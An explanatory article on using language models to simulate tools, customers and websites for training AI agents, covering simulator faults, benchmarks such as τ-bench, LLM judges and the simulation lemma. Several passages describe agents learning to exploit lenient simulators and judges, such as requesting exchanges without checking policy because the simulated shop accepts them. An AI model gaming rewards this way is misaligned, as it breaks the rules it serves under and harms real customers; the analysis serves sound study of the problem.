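# Language models as simulated tools, users and websites for training and testing AI agents

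## What a simulated agent environment is

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps. It calls software tools, operates web pages or talks to a person, and it chooses each step after reading the result of the previous one. To train or test an agent, developers need something for it to act on, such as a shop's order system, a website or a customer with a complaint. In a simulated agent environment, a second language model, the simulator, writes the replies in place of the real tool, page or person. The practice began in about 2023, and *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, dates its rapid growth from 2025. A simulator can be wrong, and an agent that practises against wrong replies may learn habits that fail in the real system.

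### The loop, and the half that a simulator replaces

Training and testing both run on a loop. The agent takes an action, often a tool call (a structured request to a program, such as a lookup in an order database). The environment updates its state, which is the facts that persist between steps, such as order records, files or what a customer has already told the agent. It then sends back an observation: a tool response, a web page or a message. The loop repeats until the episode ends, when a scoring rule assigns a number, the reward, to the trajectory, the full record of the episode. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses three reward values: 1 if an attempt meets all the criteria, 0 if it meets most of them, and −1 if it contains severe errors or meets hardly any.

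Researchers usually formalise the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, "partially observable" because the agent receives observations and never the full state. The agent's policy maps the history so far to an action. The environment's transition function T maps a state s and an action a to a new state and an observation: T(s, a) = (s′, o). A simulator stands in for T. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which presents a language world model (a model trained specifically to predict the next observation), writes the prediction roughly as

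ô(t+1) = f(c, o(≤t), a(≤t)),

where c is a prompt describing the environment and the other two terms are the observations and actions up to now. The state s no longer appears. A real shop keeps its orders in a database. A bare simulator has only the prompt and the transcript, and has to reconstruct from them at every step which orders exist and what has happened to them.

Simulators vary widely in how much of the environment they cover. A tool simulator reads a tool call and writes the response a program would have returned. A website simulator reads a click or typed input and writes the next page, usually as structured text. A user simulator writes the customer's next message. Tang and colleagues use one model with 8 billion parameters to generate the tasks, simulate the tools and the user, and grade the result. Other projects simulate only the user and keep the tools as ordinary software.

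One of the two main ways agents learn from such episodes is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate recorded examples. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, used GPT-5 and o4-mini to write whole customer-service conversations, including the tool responses, and expanded about 5,000 seed examples into 90,000. They trained the model to reproduce only the agent's turns. An agent trained this way does not learn to reproduce false tool responses, but it still learns the behaviour that followed them.

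In reinforcement learning (RL), the agent tries tasks itself, and training makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. Li and colleagues also used RL, with o4-mini writing each observation and then awarding 1 for success or 0 for failure. The simulator matters more here because it influences what the agent tries next and determines whether the attempt counts as a success.

### One refused exchange and six faults

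For example, a customer might want to exchange an office chair for a different one when the shop has processed the order but not yet delivered it. The shop's policy is that an order "can only be exchanged if its status is 'delivered'". If the agent requests the exchange anyway, the shop's program returns "Error: non-delivered order cannot be exchanged". A competent agent looks up the order first and tells the customer that the exchange has to wait. Both the rule and the error message come from τ-bench, a benchmark whose tools are ordinary program code.

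A language model simulating the order system might overlook the rule and return the order with the status "exchange requested", which is exactly what the real program writes after a valid exchange. The agent then tells the customer that the request succeeded, and a grader reading the transcript sees a satisfied customer. The reward strengthens the agent's habit of requesting exchanges without checking the status, which causes errors in the real shop.

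A simulator shows *leniency towards invalid calls* when it accepts a request that the real system would reject. Designers evidently expect this. *SynthTools* (2025), a framework for generating artificial tools, treats reliability as the key requirement, meaning that incorrect or incomplete calls must produce appropriate errors. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) prompts the simulating model not to help the agent and to reproduce the failures of the real environment.

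A *hallucinated response* contains invented content that the real system would not have returned, such as a chair that the shop has never stocked. Li and colleagues give an example from their own simulator. The agent requested a customer's profile, but the reference material contained no such lookup. The model reasoned that it could fill the remaining fields with "plausible data" and returned a complete profile with an email address and a date of birth. One remedy is to return an explicit error instead. The simulator in *Firefly* (2026) draws on recorded calls to real services and does this when no recorded call fits. However, an agent may then receive an error for a sensible request that the live service would have answered.

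Whether invented facts do harm is debatable. Tang and colleagues argue that a weather tool does not need to report the real weather in Seattle, because the agent is learning to choose the right tool, pass the right city and date, and read the answer. That seems right for the price of a chair, but it does not apply to the delivery rule, where the false response changes which action is correct.

*State drift* occurs when simulated facts gradually depart from what earlier steps established. In the example, the first lookup shows the order as processed, but three steps later the simulator treats it as delivered, although nothing has happened in between. Each response could look correct on its own. *Gecko* (2026), another tool simulator, conditions new responses on earlier ones to reduce such conflicts.

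A simulator can leak the answer because it usually has information that the agent lacks. In the system of Tang and colleagues, the prompt for the simulated tool includes the user's goal. The tool's error message might therefore include the item number of the chair the customer wants before the agent has asked about it. Developers can add instructions to the simulator's prompt, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* gives the example of an instruction to hide the answer from search results. But when Tang and colleagues removed the goal entirely from the prompts for the simulated tools, the user and the grader, the trained agent's score on a multi-turn tool-calling test fell from 46.4 to 43.0.

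An *overly cooperative user* makes the conversation too easy. The simulated customer might give the order number, the new chair and the payment method in the first message, then accept the refusal without complaint. Real customers leave things out and argue, and comparisons with human participants suggest that simulated users tend to be easier to deal with. An agent trained only with such users gets little practice in asking questions or following a policy when a customer objects.

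*Too little variety* can be detected only by comparing conversations. Each one might be realistic, but if all the simulated customers write in after delivery, the agent never encounters the refusal. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of situations their simulators produce may differ from that in real deployments. Tang and colleagues saw a related risk that their training schedule could settle into fixed pairings, such as always combining detailed instructions with an expert user, so they gave each task a 50 per cent chance of random settings within the current difficulty level.

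### Simulators and executable environments

A language model can also help build an environment by writing a program in advance, which then responds to the agent in the model's place. The result is an executable environment, meaning one that runs as code with a stored state, whether people or models wrote the code. *Agent-World* (2026) describes simulation by language models and the synthesis of such programs as separate lines of research, though the term "synthetic environments" can refer to either in reports.

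*Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest example among the sources here. Starting from a short description such as "an online shop", a model writes ten tasks users might want done, a database to support them, sample records, the tools in Python, and code that compares the database before and after the agent's work. If a component fails to run, the model receives the error and tries again, up to five times. The pipeline produced 1,000 environments, averaging about 2,000 lines of code and 35 tools each.

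Wang and colleagues prefer code to a language-model simulator, which hallucinates state changes and may need a model call for every step. Their own environments also contain errors, because they tolerated errors of up to 10 per cent at each stage to save money. Since a tool may fail or update a record only partly, they have a language model make the final judgement on a task, using the trajectory and the results of the checking code.

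The model that writes a shop's code can omit the delivery rule as easily as a simulator can. But the rule is then missing from every episode, so a developer can find and fix the gap, whereas a simulator may apply the rule in one conversation and not in the next. Tang and colleagues object that coded environments stay fixed once created, so they are too easy for some agents and too hard for others. The survey by Li and colleagues suggests using code where the rules are fixed and can be written down, and a language model where the behaviour is open-ended. Many environments mix the two, since a shop may need both an exchange rule, which suits code, and an annoyed customer, which suits a language model.

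### Why developers simulate

Cost is the most common reason given for simulating an environment. Reinforcement learning requires thousands of interactions with a stable, fast environment, and Wang and colleagues point out that many services have no public interface. Existing interfaces may be closed to researchers or may stop working. *CRITICTOOL* (2025), a test of how models handle tool errors, could not call every interface in its collection because some required permissions it lacked. It looks for a stored response first, then calls the real service, and uses GPT-4o to simulate a response only when both fail.

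Simulation has its own bill, however. In one benchmark described below, the simulated user cost $0.23 per task while the agent itself cost $0.38.

Some actions are also unsafe to practise, because an untrained agent makes many mistakes and a payment or file deletion may be impossible to reverse. ToolEmu, an emulator for exposing the risks of agents that misuse tools, addresses the same concern.

The Qwen Team says the point of a simulator is control, not cost reduction. A developer can write into the prompt that a computer has 2 GB of free disk space, that a large software package should download normally, and that the installation should then fail for lack of room. Waiting for that failure on real machines would take a long time. A simulator can also return partial results, so that the agent has to take further steps to get the rest. Control is the most interesting reason to use a simulator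 because it would apply even if real services were free, but it depends on simulated failures resembling real ones.

### τ-bench and τ²-bench

Researchers in this area often use two benchmarks to test agents and sometimes to train them. One is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which has two customer-service settings, a shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. The agent receives a written policy and a set of tools, and has to help a customer whose goal it learns only through conversation. The tools are deterministic Python functions that operate on a database. The customer is a language model, originally GPT-4, with a hidden instruction that sets its identity, wishes and mood (for example, "in debt and sad today, but very brief").

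The reward is 1 if the final database matches the single correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed, and 0 otherwise. An attempt can meet both conditions and still break the policy, for example by processing a return without asking for confirmation. The tools don't enforce every rule. The shop's program blocks an early exchange, but the airline's program will change a basic economy ticket even though the policy forbids it, so the agent has to refuse the change itself. A faithful simulator of the airline's program would need to allow the same forbidden changes.

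Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, which measures consistency as the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C counts combinations. An agent that succeeds in three trials out of four has an average success rate of 75 per cent but an estimated pass^2 of 3/6, or 50 per cent. In 2024, GPT-4o's average success rate in the shop was 61 per cent, and its pass^8 was below 25 per cent.

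The successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), adds a telecom setting in which the simulated user acts as well as talks. The user has 30 tools for operating a mock phone, such as a switch for airplane mode, and the agent has to guide it through the repair. A program combines small faults into 2,285 tasks, and the standard test uses 114 of them. An attempt succeeds if the final state passes certain checks, for instance that the phone has service again.

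Barres and colleagues also had people read conversations and mark the simulated user's mistakes.

| Setting | Conversations with a user error | With an error that made the task impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 16% | 6% |

They attribute the lower telecom figures to the phone, whose code limits what the simulated user can do and report. The samples are small, with 50 conversations for telecom. The annotators checked obedience to instructions, tool use and natural flow, but not whether a real customer would have behaved the same way.

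This design affects how to interpret many results. When a study compares simulation with a "real" environment, the real one is often an executable benchmark. Li and colleagues used OfficeBench, a set of office tasks in software, as their real environment. They made no such comparison on τ²-bench because its own environment already needs a simulated user. Some studies use live systems, such as an actual search engine. But a higher τ²-bench score after training in simulation shows that the agent's skills transfer to a set of Python functions and a customer played by another language model.

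## How a language model simulates tools and websites

Simulators differ mainly in what developers add to the prompt and transcript: a sample conversation, a list of the simulator's earlier answers, a written record of the system's state, or training on recorded interactions. These additions make the responses more consistent, but they do less to make the simulator refuse requests that the real system would refuse, such as the early exchange of the office chair.

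### A prompted simulator

The simplest design uses a general-purpose model with a long prompt. Li and colleagues, who call their system Simia, use o4-mini in this way for customer-service tasks. The prompt contains the shop's policy, the tool specifications, one complete reference conversation, the conversation so far and the agent's latest message. The model then has to work through these steps:

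1. If the message contains a tool call, check its format. A call with broken syntax or without the required tags receives an error message.
2. If the format is correct, look for a related result in the reference conversation and reuse it.
3. If the reference conversation has no related result, make up a reasonable one from the call's parameters.
4. If the agent has written to the customer instead, write the customer's next message along the lines of the reference conversation, or end the episode if the task is finished.

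Reusing results works well while the agent stays close to the reference conversation. But an agent in reinforcement learning is supposed to try other routes, and the further it strays, the more observations the simulating model has to invent.

The only explicit check in these steps is for format. The prompt includes the policy, but no step requires the model to compare an exchange request with the order's status. A correctly formatted request that comes too early therefore passes the check, and the model refuses it only if it happens to apply the policy.

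Li and colleagues use a stricter prompt for office software. It lists the permitted actions for each application, and the model must reject any other action before it simulates a result. The prompt also has a field for the task's "testbed data", which seems to conflict with the paper's general claim that models can simulate an environment without access to such data.

To generate data for supervised fine-tuning, Li and colleagues have a model write each conversation in a single call. Beforehand, a model filters the seed conversations for completeness, logic and format. Afterwards, a program repairs broken syntax and discards conversations that call nonexistent tools. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the content is still only as correct as the model that wrote it. The same model writes the tool request and the reply in one pass, so there is no separate system to refuse a call.

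### Remembering earlier answers

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts the same task many times. If the simulator improvises, the same lookup might show a chair in stock in one attempt and sold out in the next. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, explain why this disturbs training. The training algorithm estimates the advantage of each action, which is how much better the attempt turned out than expected, and adjusts the agent in proportion:

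ĝ = ∇θ log πθ(a | s) · Â

π is the agent's policy, θ is its parameters, and Â is the estimated advantage of action a in situation s. The first factor is the direction of parameter change that makes the action more likely, and Â sets the size and sign of the change. If the same lookup leads to success once and to failure the next time only because the simulator generated a different response, one update can make the lookup more likely and the other can make it less likely. Real services vary too, but the agent can learn something from that variation.

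Lyu and colleagues solve this by keeping a list for each task that pairs each past call (the tool's name and arguments) with the simulator's response. When a new valid call arrives, the simulator looks for a past call with the same meaning and bases its response on that entry. If it finds none, it writes a new response and adds it to the list. The model searches the list and writes the response in a single pass.

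The list stays short because each task has its own tools, about four on average. With 16 attempts at a task and ten calls per attempt, the list could hold at most 160 entries, and after training it averaged about 30. Lyu and colleagues can therefore put the entire list in the simulator's prompt instead of building a search system for it.

The weakness of this design is that each entry identifies a call by its tool and arguments but doesn't record the state. Suppose the agent looks up an order, makes a valid exchange and looks up the order again. Both lookups use the same tool and arguments, but the second should show the status "exchange requested". A simulator that followed the list literally would return the old status. The list therefore suits information that doesn't change during an episode, such as product descriptions or old log files, but can't by itself represent the effects of an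 action.

### Keeping a record of the state

*Gecko* tracks changes by giving the simulator a written state to read and update. A program first checks that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right names, types and ranges. A language model then looks for errors of meaning, such as "Apple Inc." where a stock tool needs the ticker symbol AAPL. If the call passes, another model call writes the response from the request, the tool's specification and the current state, and a further call updates the state. For example, if the state lists three apples in a shopping cart and the agent removes one, the updated state lists two.

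A model writes the initial record from the task description and the tool specifications, so the record is partly guesswork. If the agent looks up an order that isn't in the record, the simulator is told to invent a realistic one and never to reply "not found". The system can store the invented order as fact so that later responses agree with it.

The instructions for changes are equally lenient. A request to create, modify or delete something succeeds unless it contradicts the record, and the simulator must not add constraints beyond the tool's definition and the stored state. In the chair example, the simulator can refuse the exchange if the tool's description mentions the delivery rule, but its instructions require it to accept the exchange if the rule exists only in the shop's program code. An explicit record reduces state drift but does not remove this leniency.

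*Gecko* uses simulation to let an agent rehearse a task before real execution, rather than to train it. The agent tries the task, receives feedback and can retry up to three times, each time from the same starting state. A plan that passes goes into the prompt for the real attempt. On multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.0 to 72.0 per cent. Most of the gain depended on the judge that tells the agent what it has not yet done. Removing the judge lowered accuracy to 61.5 per cent, while removing the state record lowered it to 68.0. Merging every component into one prompt lowered it to 58.0 per cent, which is worse than GPT-4o's result with no rehearsal.

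In these tests the same model generally planned the tool calls, wrote the responses, tracked the state and judged the outcome, so the gain cannot be explained by help from a stronger model. However, the same error can carry through every stage. For example, a model that wrongly treats undelivered goods as exchangeable may request the exchange, grant it and then approve the result.

Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, take the opposite approach to missing facts. For a shopping and payments assistant at PayPal, they prepared 208 scenarios. Each one contains the user's goal, the facts the user knows, the initial facts of the system, the expected final state and the expected behaviour of the agent. The tool simulator f produces a response r from three inputs,

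r = f(s₀, s̃, q),

where s₀ is the initial system facts, s̃ is the current state as another model has inferred it, and q is the agent's request. The simulator must not add information that these inputs don't support. The price of this strictness is preparation, since the scenario has to contain every fact that an agent might reasonably ask for. When Chuang and colleagues removed facts at random, the simulator invented more.

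The tracker in *Gecko* updates the state by editing the previous record, so a mistake can persist. Chuang and colleagues instead have a model infer the state from the whole transcript after each tool call. This avoids building on an earlier error, but the model has to read a longer transcript each time.

Their tracker changes the state only when the tool's response reports success, so the record matches the conversation. But if the simulated tool wrongly accepts the early exchange, the tracker will record it as accepted even though it breaks the shop's rules.

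### Training a model to be the simulator

The designs so far rely on what a general-purpose model already knows about software. Developers can also train a model specifically to simulate tools and websites, and the results then depend heavily on where the example responses come from.

In *GTM*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model to simulate any tool from its description. To create training examples, a second language model proposed fields such as finance and healthcare, divided them into subfields and wrote tools for each. Tools from two existing collections brought the total to more than 20,000. The second model also wrote calls and responses for these tools, and automatic checks removed examples with wrong formats, contradictory parameters or responses that did not fit the call. Because the examples do not record the output of real tools, the small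 model mostly learns what a tool would plausibly return.

Ren and colleagues included failures in the training data. They altered valid calls by using a wrong data type, leaving out a required parameter, adding an unknown one or inserting an unsuitable value, then paired each faulty call with an error message. All four faults are in the call itself, so this training doesn't cover the request to exchange the chair, which has correct parameters of the correct types and fails only because of the order's status.

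Simulating a search engine poses a different problem, because a small model lacks most of the facts that a search is supposed to find. During training, Ren and colleagues therefore give GTM the correct answer to the agent's question and have it write search results based on that answer. They do the same for a document retrieval tool. This makes the results useful, but it can cause the answer leak described earlier. A vague query might return exactly the right fact because the simulator has already been given the answer, and the agent then gets little practice in rephrasing failed queries. Ren and colleagues test the trained agents with the real search tool, where relying on vague queries would lower their scores. They mention ZeroSearch as an earlier attempt to replace web search with a model, and criticise it for being limited to search.

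Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *WebWorld*, trained their simulators on recordings from real websites. The simulator represents a page mainly as an accessibility tree, a text outline of its buttons, links and input fields. Given an instruction I and the history h of pages and actions, it predicts the next page s:

s(t+1) ~ Pθ(· | I, h(t))

Training adjusts the parameters θ to make the recorded next pages as probable as possible, which means minimising

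L(θ) = −E [ Σₜ log Pθ(s(t+1) | I, h(t)) ].

The sum runs over the steps of a recording, and E is the average over all recordings. The loss is small when the model assigns high probability to the page that followed.

A language model writes a page one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, and the log-probability of the page is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Much of a page may stay the same after a click. The few words that report whether the shop accepted an exchange contribute only a small part of the loss, although the agent's next decision depends on them.

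Xiao and colleagues collected the recordings in three ways. Programs that clicked and typed at random produced 293,000 short recordings. Language-model agents that set their own goals added 38,000 longer ones of up to 30 steps, and agents with assigned tasks added another 94,000. Converted formats and other data brought the total to 1.06 million. In a second stage, they trained the model on about 1,000 examples in which it reasons about the effect of the action before writing the page.

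Xiao and colleagues removed steps in which the page did not change, for instance because it failed to load, and kept only successful attempts at the assigned tasks. This removes noise, but also examples of buttons that do nothing and many of the ways a task can fail. A model trained on the remaining data could learn that actions usually work, and so simulate a web where they succeed too often.

*WebWorld* improves on several earlier web simulators by using more history. Those models predicted the next page from the latest one alone, so their predictions could not reflect an item that the agent had put in the cart three pages before.

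The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* applies this kind of training to websites and six other kinds of environment: external tools, search, command-line terminals, software engineering, Android phones and desktop operating systems. The team drew on more than ten million recorded trajectories from its own virtual machines, public terminal recordings and logs, and its earlier agent training. Phone and desktop screens appear as structured text, not as images.

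Training has three stages:

- **Continued pre-training** uses recorded interactions and specialist texts to teach the model how environments respond. The model predicts the observation without reasoning first.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** teaches it to reason about the consequences of an action before it writes the observation.
- **Reinforcement learning** has the simulator write observations and rewards it for their quality, combining scores from written criteria with rule-based checks.

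The last stage can correct the weakness of the likelihood objective, because a judge can give a false order status more weight than a misplaced label. The Qwen Team warns that the reinforcement learning in this stage amplifies flaws in the data, so the team put most of its data preparation into the material for the second and third stages.

At run time, the simulator receives a system prompt with five parts. For a terminal, the *task description* is an instruction to produce the exact output a real machine would show. The *action space* lists the possible keystrokes and commands. The *initial state* specifies the operating system, installed packages, free disk space and working directory. Optional *demonstrations* give sample commands with their output. The *simulation instruction* sets special conditions, such as the full disk mentioned earlier.

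The initial state matters most for accuracy because it limits how much the model has to make up. Once the simulation starts, the model, like a prompted simulator, has no separate record to update.

### A simulator that works as an agent

Trace2Env, the system in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, combines recorded behaviour with an explicit state and needs no training. It is intended for developers who have logs of a system but can't run it. One agent works on the task, while a second simulates the environment and can look things up before it answers.

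The second agent consults a "worldbook" that a model has compiled from the logs. It describes the possible actions and kinds of state, keeps original examples of actions and their results, and states rules that seem to hold across many recordings, with references to the recordings that support each rule. The compiling model finds these rules by comparing cases. If the logs contain one exchange that succeeded after delivery and another that failed before it, the model can infer that exchanges are possible only after delivery. It can't make this comparison if nobody in the logs tried an early exchange.

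During an episode, the environment agent also has a record of the current state and a memory of earlier turns. These are kept separate from the worldbook because a log may show how a terminal displays a file that doesn't exist in the current state. The agent therefore classifies each example it retrieves as supporting evidence, uncertain evidence or a guide to format only. If the state record doesn't mention something, the agent treats it as unknown rather than assuming it doesn't exist.

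The agent then proposes an observation and a list of changes to the state. A program tries out the changes on a copy of the state and makes them permanent only if they pass the worldbook's rules and constraints. The observation and the changes need to be separate because an action can change the state without producing any visible output. For example, when a file is deleted, the terminal may print nothing, but a later attempt to read the file has to fail.

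This goes further than the records described above, because a program can reject a change before the agent sees its result. But the program can enforce only the rules in the worldbook. Where no rule applies, the environment agent may still infer a change, so incomplete logs can leave the simulation relying on a language model's judgement.

### Scoring without a database

τ-bench compares the final database with the correct one. A fully simulated environment has no such database, so a language model has to judge the attempt. The designs differ in what they give the judge to compare it with.

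| Design | Standard for the judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The policy and general criteria | 1 or 0 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Subgoals, questions the agent must ask, forbidden actions | A score between 0 and 1 |
| *Gecko* | A checklist written from the request and the policy | Success, or a list of unmet items |
| Chuang and colleagues | A final state and agent behaviour specified in advance | Completed, failed through user error, or failed through agent error |

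The judge used by Li and colleagues reads the policy and the whole conversation. It is sensibly instructed to fail an agent that broke a rule, even if the agent fulfilled the request, and to fail an agent that made a malformed tool call. But if an agent requests the exchange without looking up the order and the simulator accepts, nothing in the conversation shows that the chair has not arrived, so even a careful judge has no evidence of the violation.

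A checklist divides the decision into smaller questions. In *Gecko*, a model writes the checklist from the request and the policy, preferably with four to eight items. For any task that changes data, one item must check that the agent changed nothing beyond what the user asked for. A judge then marks each item as completed, in progress, failed or rejected as impossible, using the state record as its main evidence. This gives the agent more useful feedback than a single verdict. However, the judge is still comparing one model's list with another model's record, and if the simulator invented the order, the judge is relying on made-up data.

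Lyu and colleagues base their criteria on attempts by stronger models. They begin with a planned workflow, such as checking logs, verifying a database and undoing a faulty update. Strong models then attempt the task, and a language model extracts from those attempts the subgoals that belong to the workflow. If the attempts leave too many steps undone, Lyu and colleagues discard the task. The reward for an attempt, with the averaging that they describe, is

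R = A · (G + Q) / 2,

where G is the fraction of subgoals that the agent reached and Q is the fraction of required exchanges with the user that took place. A is 0 if the agent did anything on the task's list of forbidden actions and 1 otherwise. Partial credit gives the algorithm more to learn from than success or failure alone.

The factor A can also compensate for a lenient simulator, but only for actions that a person or model thought to prohibit in advance. For example, if the list forbids exchanging an order before checking that it has arrived, an agent that does this earns no reward, even when the simulated shop accepts the request.

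Specifying the outcome in advance seems to be the firmest of these standards. In the method of Chuang and colleagues, the scenario could give the judge the fact missing from the conversation, that the order is undelivered, and specify that the order's status should be unchanged at the end. A final status of "exchange requested" would then count as a failure. Agents can still take different routes to the goal, because the judge evaluates the outcome and the agent's messages instead of a fixed sequence of calls.

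The judge can still be wrong. Chuang and colleagues report that people and the judge agreed over 90 per cent of the time. They had two human experts and the judge label 50 conversations. All three gave the same label in 82.7 per cent of cases for whether the agent had achieved the goal, and in 94.7 per cent for each of two questions about invented content. These three figures average 90.7 per cent, which matches the reported agreement. The first figure matters most for a training reward, but it does not show how often the judge was wrong, because the two experts may have disagreed with each other.

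Changing the judge also changed the scores. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge and GPT-5 as simulator, the best agent's success rate fell from 85.8 per cent in the original set-up to 75.8 per cent, and a smaller model's fell from 65.6 to 53.8 per cent. The ranking of the five agents stayed the same, including when Gemini ran the entire simulation. Such scores seem more reliable for ranking agents than for estimating how often an agent would succeed.

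### Mixing in real tools and program code

Developers can simulate some tools and run others for real. When *Gecko* rehearses τ²-bench tasks, tools that only read data run on the benchmark's actual database, and tools that change data are simulated. Six of the 13 retail tools and six of the 12 airline tools are read-only. The agent sees the actual orders and flights, and its mistakes don't change the database. The problem is that after the agent exchanges an item in simulation, the database still shows the original order.

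Lyu and colleagues choose between simulation and real execution by type of task. They simulate their invented tools, which have no real version, and use the reward described above. For maths and search problems, where exact execution takes few resources, they use a real Python environment and check the final answer. Ren and colleagues tried switching over time, with simulated responses early in training and real ones later.

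Building an executable environment by hand can be slow. AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps, took 14 months and required about 60,000 lines of code for the engine, 40,000 for the benchmark and 1,800 tests, according to Chuang and colleagues. The Agent World Model pipeline of Wang and colleagues has a language model write the code instead. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* describes another system, Terminal-Universe, which rebuilds working terminal environments from recordings of agents, but warns that such recordings may lack details that a complex system needs to run.

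Stored state removes several of the faults in the chair example. The order's status stays the same between steps unless code changes it. A lookup with ordinary database code returns the same record each time, or an error if no record exists, and the tool has no access to the customer's hidden goal. The judge can also check the final database, which is more reliable evidence than a conversation.

Other faults move from the simulator into the code. A delivery rule missing from the shop's program may also be missing from the checking script if the same model wrote both. The sample data can also make tasks too easy. Because Wang and colleagues' pipeline builds the database around the tasks, a search for office chairs might return little besides the one the customer wants. The database also doesn't change how the customer behaves, so a customer still played by a language model can be as cooperative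 as before.

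## What theory predicts about learning from an imperfect simulator

Reinforcement learning theory partly answers the question of how accurate a simulator needs to be. The simulation lemma limits how far an agent's score in simulation can differ from its score in the real environment, given the size of the simulator's errors at each step. But this limit applies to an agent whose behaviour stays fixed. Training changes the behaviour and can move the agent towards the situations that the simulator gets wrong.

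### How one-step errors add up

Kearns and Singh introduced the simulation lemma in 2002, and Lobel and Parr proved its tightest version in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024). The error measure here is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the real shop always refuses an early exchange and the simulator refuses it 98 per cent of the time, the total variation at that step is 0.02.

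Take an episode of H steps that ends with a reward between 0 and 1, and assume that the grading is the same in both worlds. Suppose the simulator's next step is always within total variation ε of the real one, whatever has happened so far. If J is the expected reward of a fixed policy in the real environment and Ĵ is its expected reward in simulation, then

|J − Ĵ| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ Hε.

The proof uses a technique called coupling, which runs the two worlds side by side. *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) uses coupling for a simulated city in which an agent manages two workers who build desk lamps.

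1. Both worlds start from the same history. While the histories match, the agent sees the same thing in both, so it can take the same action in both.
2. The distributions of the next event overlap by at least 1 − ε. One can therefore draw the two events jointly so that they are identical with at least that probability.
3. After H steps, the histories still match with probability at least (1 − ε)^H.
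4. Matching histories earn the same reward, and the rewards of any others differ by at most 1. The expected rewards therefore differ by at most the probability of a mismatch.

If the simulator's error per step is ε = 0.02 and an episode lasts H = 30 steps, the simulated and real histories match throughout with probability 0.98^30, or about 0.55, so the expected rewards can differ by about 0.45. An agent that succeeds in 80 per cent of simulated episodes might then succeed in only 35 per cent of real ones. The simpler bound Hε gives 0.6 because it adds 0.02 at every step, even when the histories have already diverged. To guarantee a difference below 0.1 over 30 steps, the error per step would have to be about 0.35 per cent or less.

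The bound is as tight as these assumptions allow. In an example based on one by Lobel and Parr, the real system never breaks down, but the simulator breaks down permanently with probability ε at each step. If a system earns a reward of 1 for still working after H steps, the expected rewards differ by exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^H.

Most errors do less damage than the bound allows. Total variation counts every difference equally, so a simulator that invents the price of a chair can have an error of 1 at that step even if the price affects nothing. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, checked a related bound on 525 artificial control problems. It always held, but in the median case it was about 65 times the actual difference.

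### Why training finds the errors

Suppose policy A looks up an order's status before requesting an exchange and succeeds 70 per cent of the time, both in the real shop and in the simulator. Policy B skips the lookup. It succeeds 40 per cent of the time in the real shop but 80 per cent in the simulator, because the simulator accepts early exchanges. Training on simulated rewards selects B. The developer sees the simulated success rate rise from 70 to 80 per cent while the real rate falls from 70 to 40.

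If the test recordings come from A, they contain no early exchange requests, so the simulator may have reproduced every recorded step perfectly and passed every accuracy test beforehand. The lemma still holds, because ε must also cover the steps B takes.

Ahmed and Khalil state the lemma in a form that makes this dependence visible. With rewards between 0 and 1, it reads

|J − Ĵ| ≤ Σₜ E[ε(hₜ, aₜ)],

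where ε(hₜ, aₜ) is the simulator's error after history hₜ and action aₜ, and the average E is over the situations that this particular agent reaches in the real environment. For A the sum is zero. For B it must be at least 0.4. Now imagine a test set in which one step in a hundred is an unchecked exchange request, with an error of 0.4, and all other steps are perfect. The average error is 0.004, which over 30 steps suggests a difference of at most 0.12. That figure is valid only for an agent that makes such requests as rarely as the recordings do.

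Lobel and Parr also bound the loss from choosing the best policy in simulation. In the example, the loss breaks down as

J(A) − J(B) = [J(A) − Ĵ(A)] + [Ĵ(A) − Ĵ(B)] + [Ĵ(B) − J(B)] = 0 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3.

The middle term can't be positive, because training chose the policy with the higher simulated score. The loss is therefore at most the sum of the two simulation errors, which is at most twice the bound for a single policy. For the earlier case of 30 steps and an error of 0.02, this doubled bound is about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it allows almost any loss. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves more generally that a model with low prediction error can still rank two policies in the wrong order.

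*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports the same problem with rebuilt simulators for a four-legged robot, which predicted held-out recordings accurately but were useless for training. None of the 10,000 recorded rows was a fall. While the robot's policies trained inside the simulators, at most 0.2 per cent of 512 episodes ended in a fall, but outside the simulators the same policies fell in all 80 test episodes. The failed policies had also moved 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than a policy that worked. Website simulators may have the same problem, since *WebWorld* keeps only the successful attempts at its assigned tasks.

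More data helps only with some errors. Ahmed and Khalil distinguish three sources:

- **Bias** is the simulator's departure from facts it was given. If the delivery rule is in the prompt and the model ignores it, recording more exchanges will not help, though an audit can find the error.
- **Estimation error** comes from having few observations of a situation. In their real trial, technicians missed a promised time in three of five cases, and they calculate that pinning down the rate to within 0.1 would take about 65 cases.
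- **Coverage error** comes from situations that nobody observed, such as an early exchange missing from the logs. None of their own checks measures it.

### Random and systematic errors

GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, compares a group of attempts at the same task. It calculates each attempt's advantage as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Simulator errors affect training through this comparison, so it matters a lot whether they affect all attempts alike or favour one kind of behaviour.

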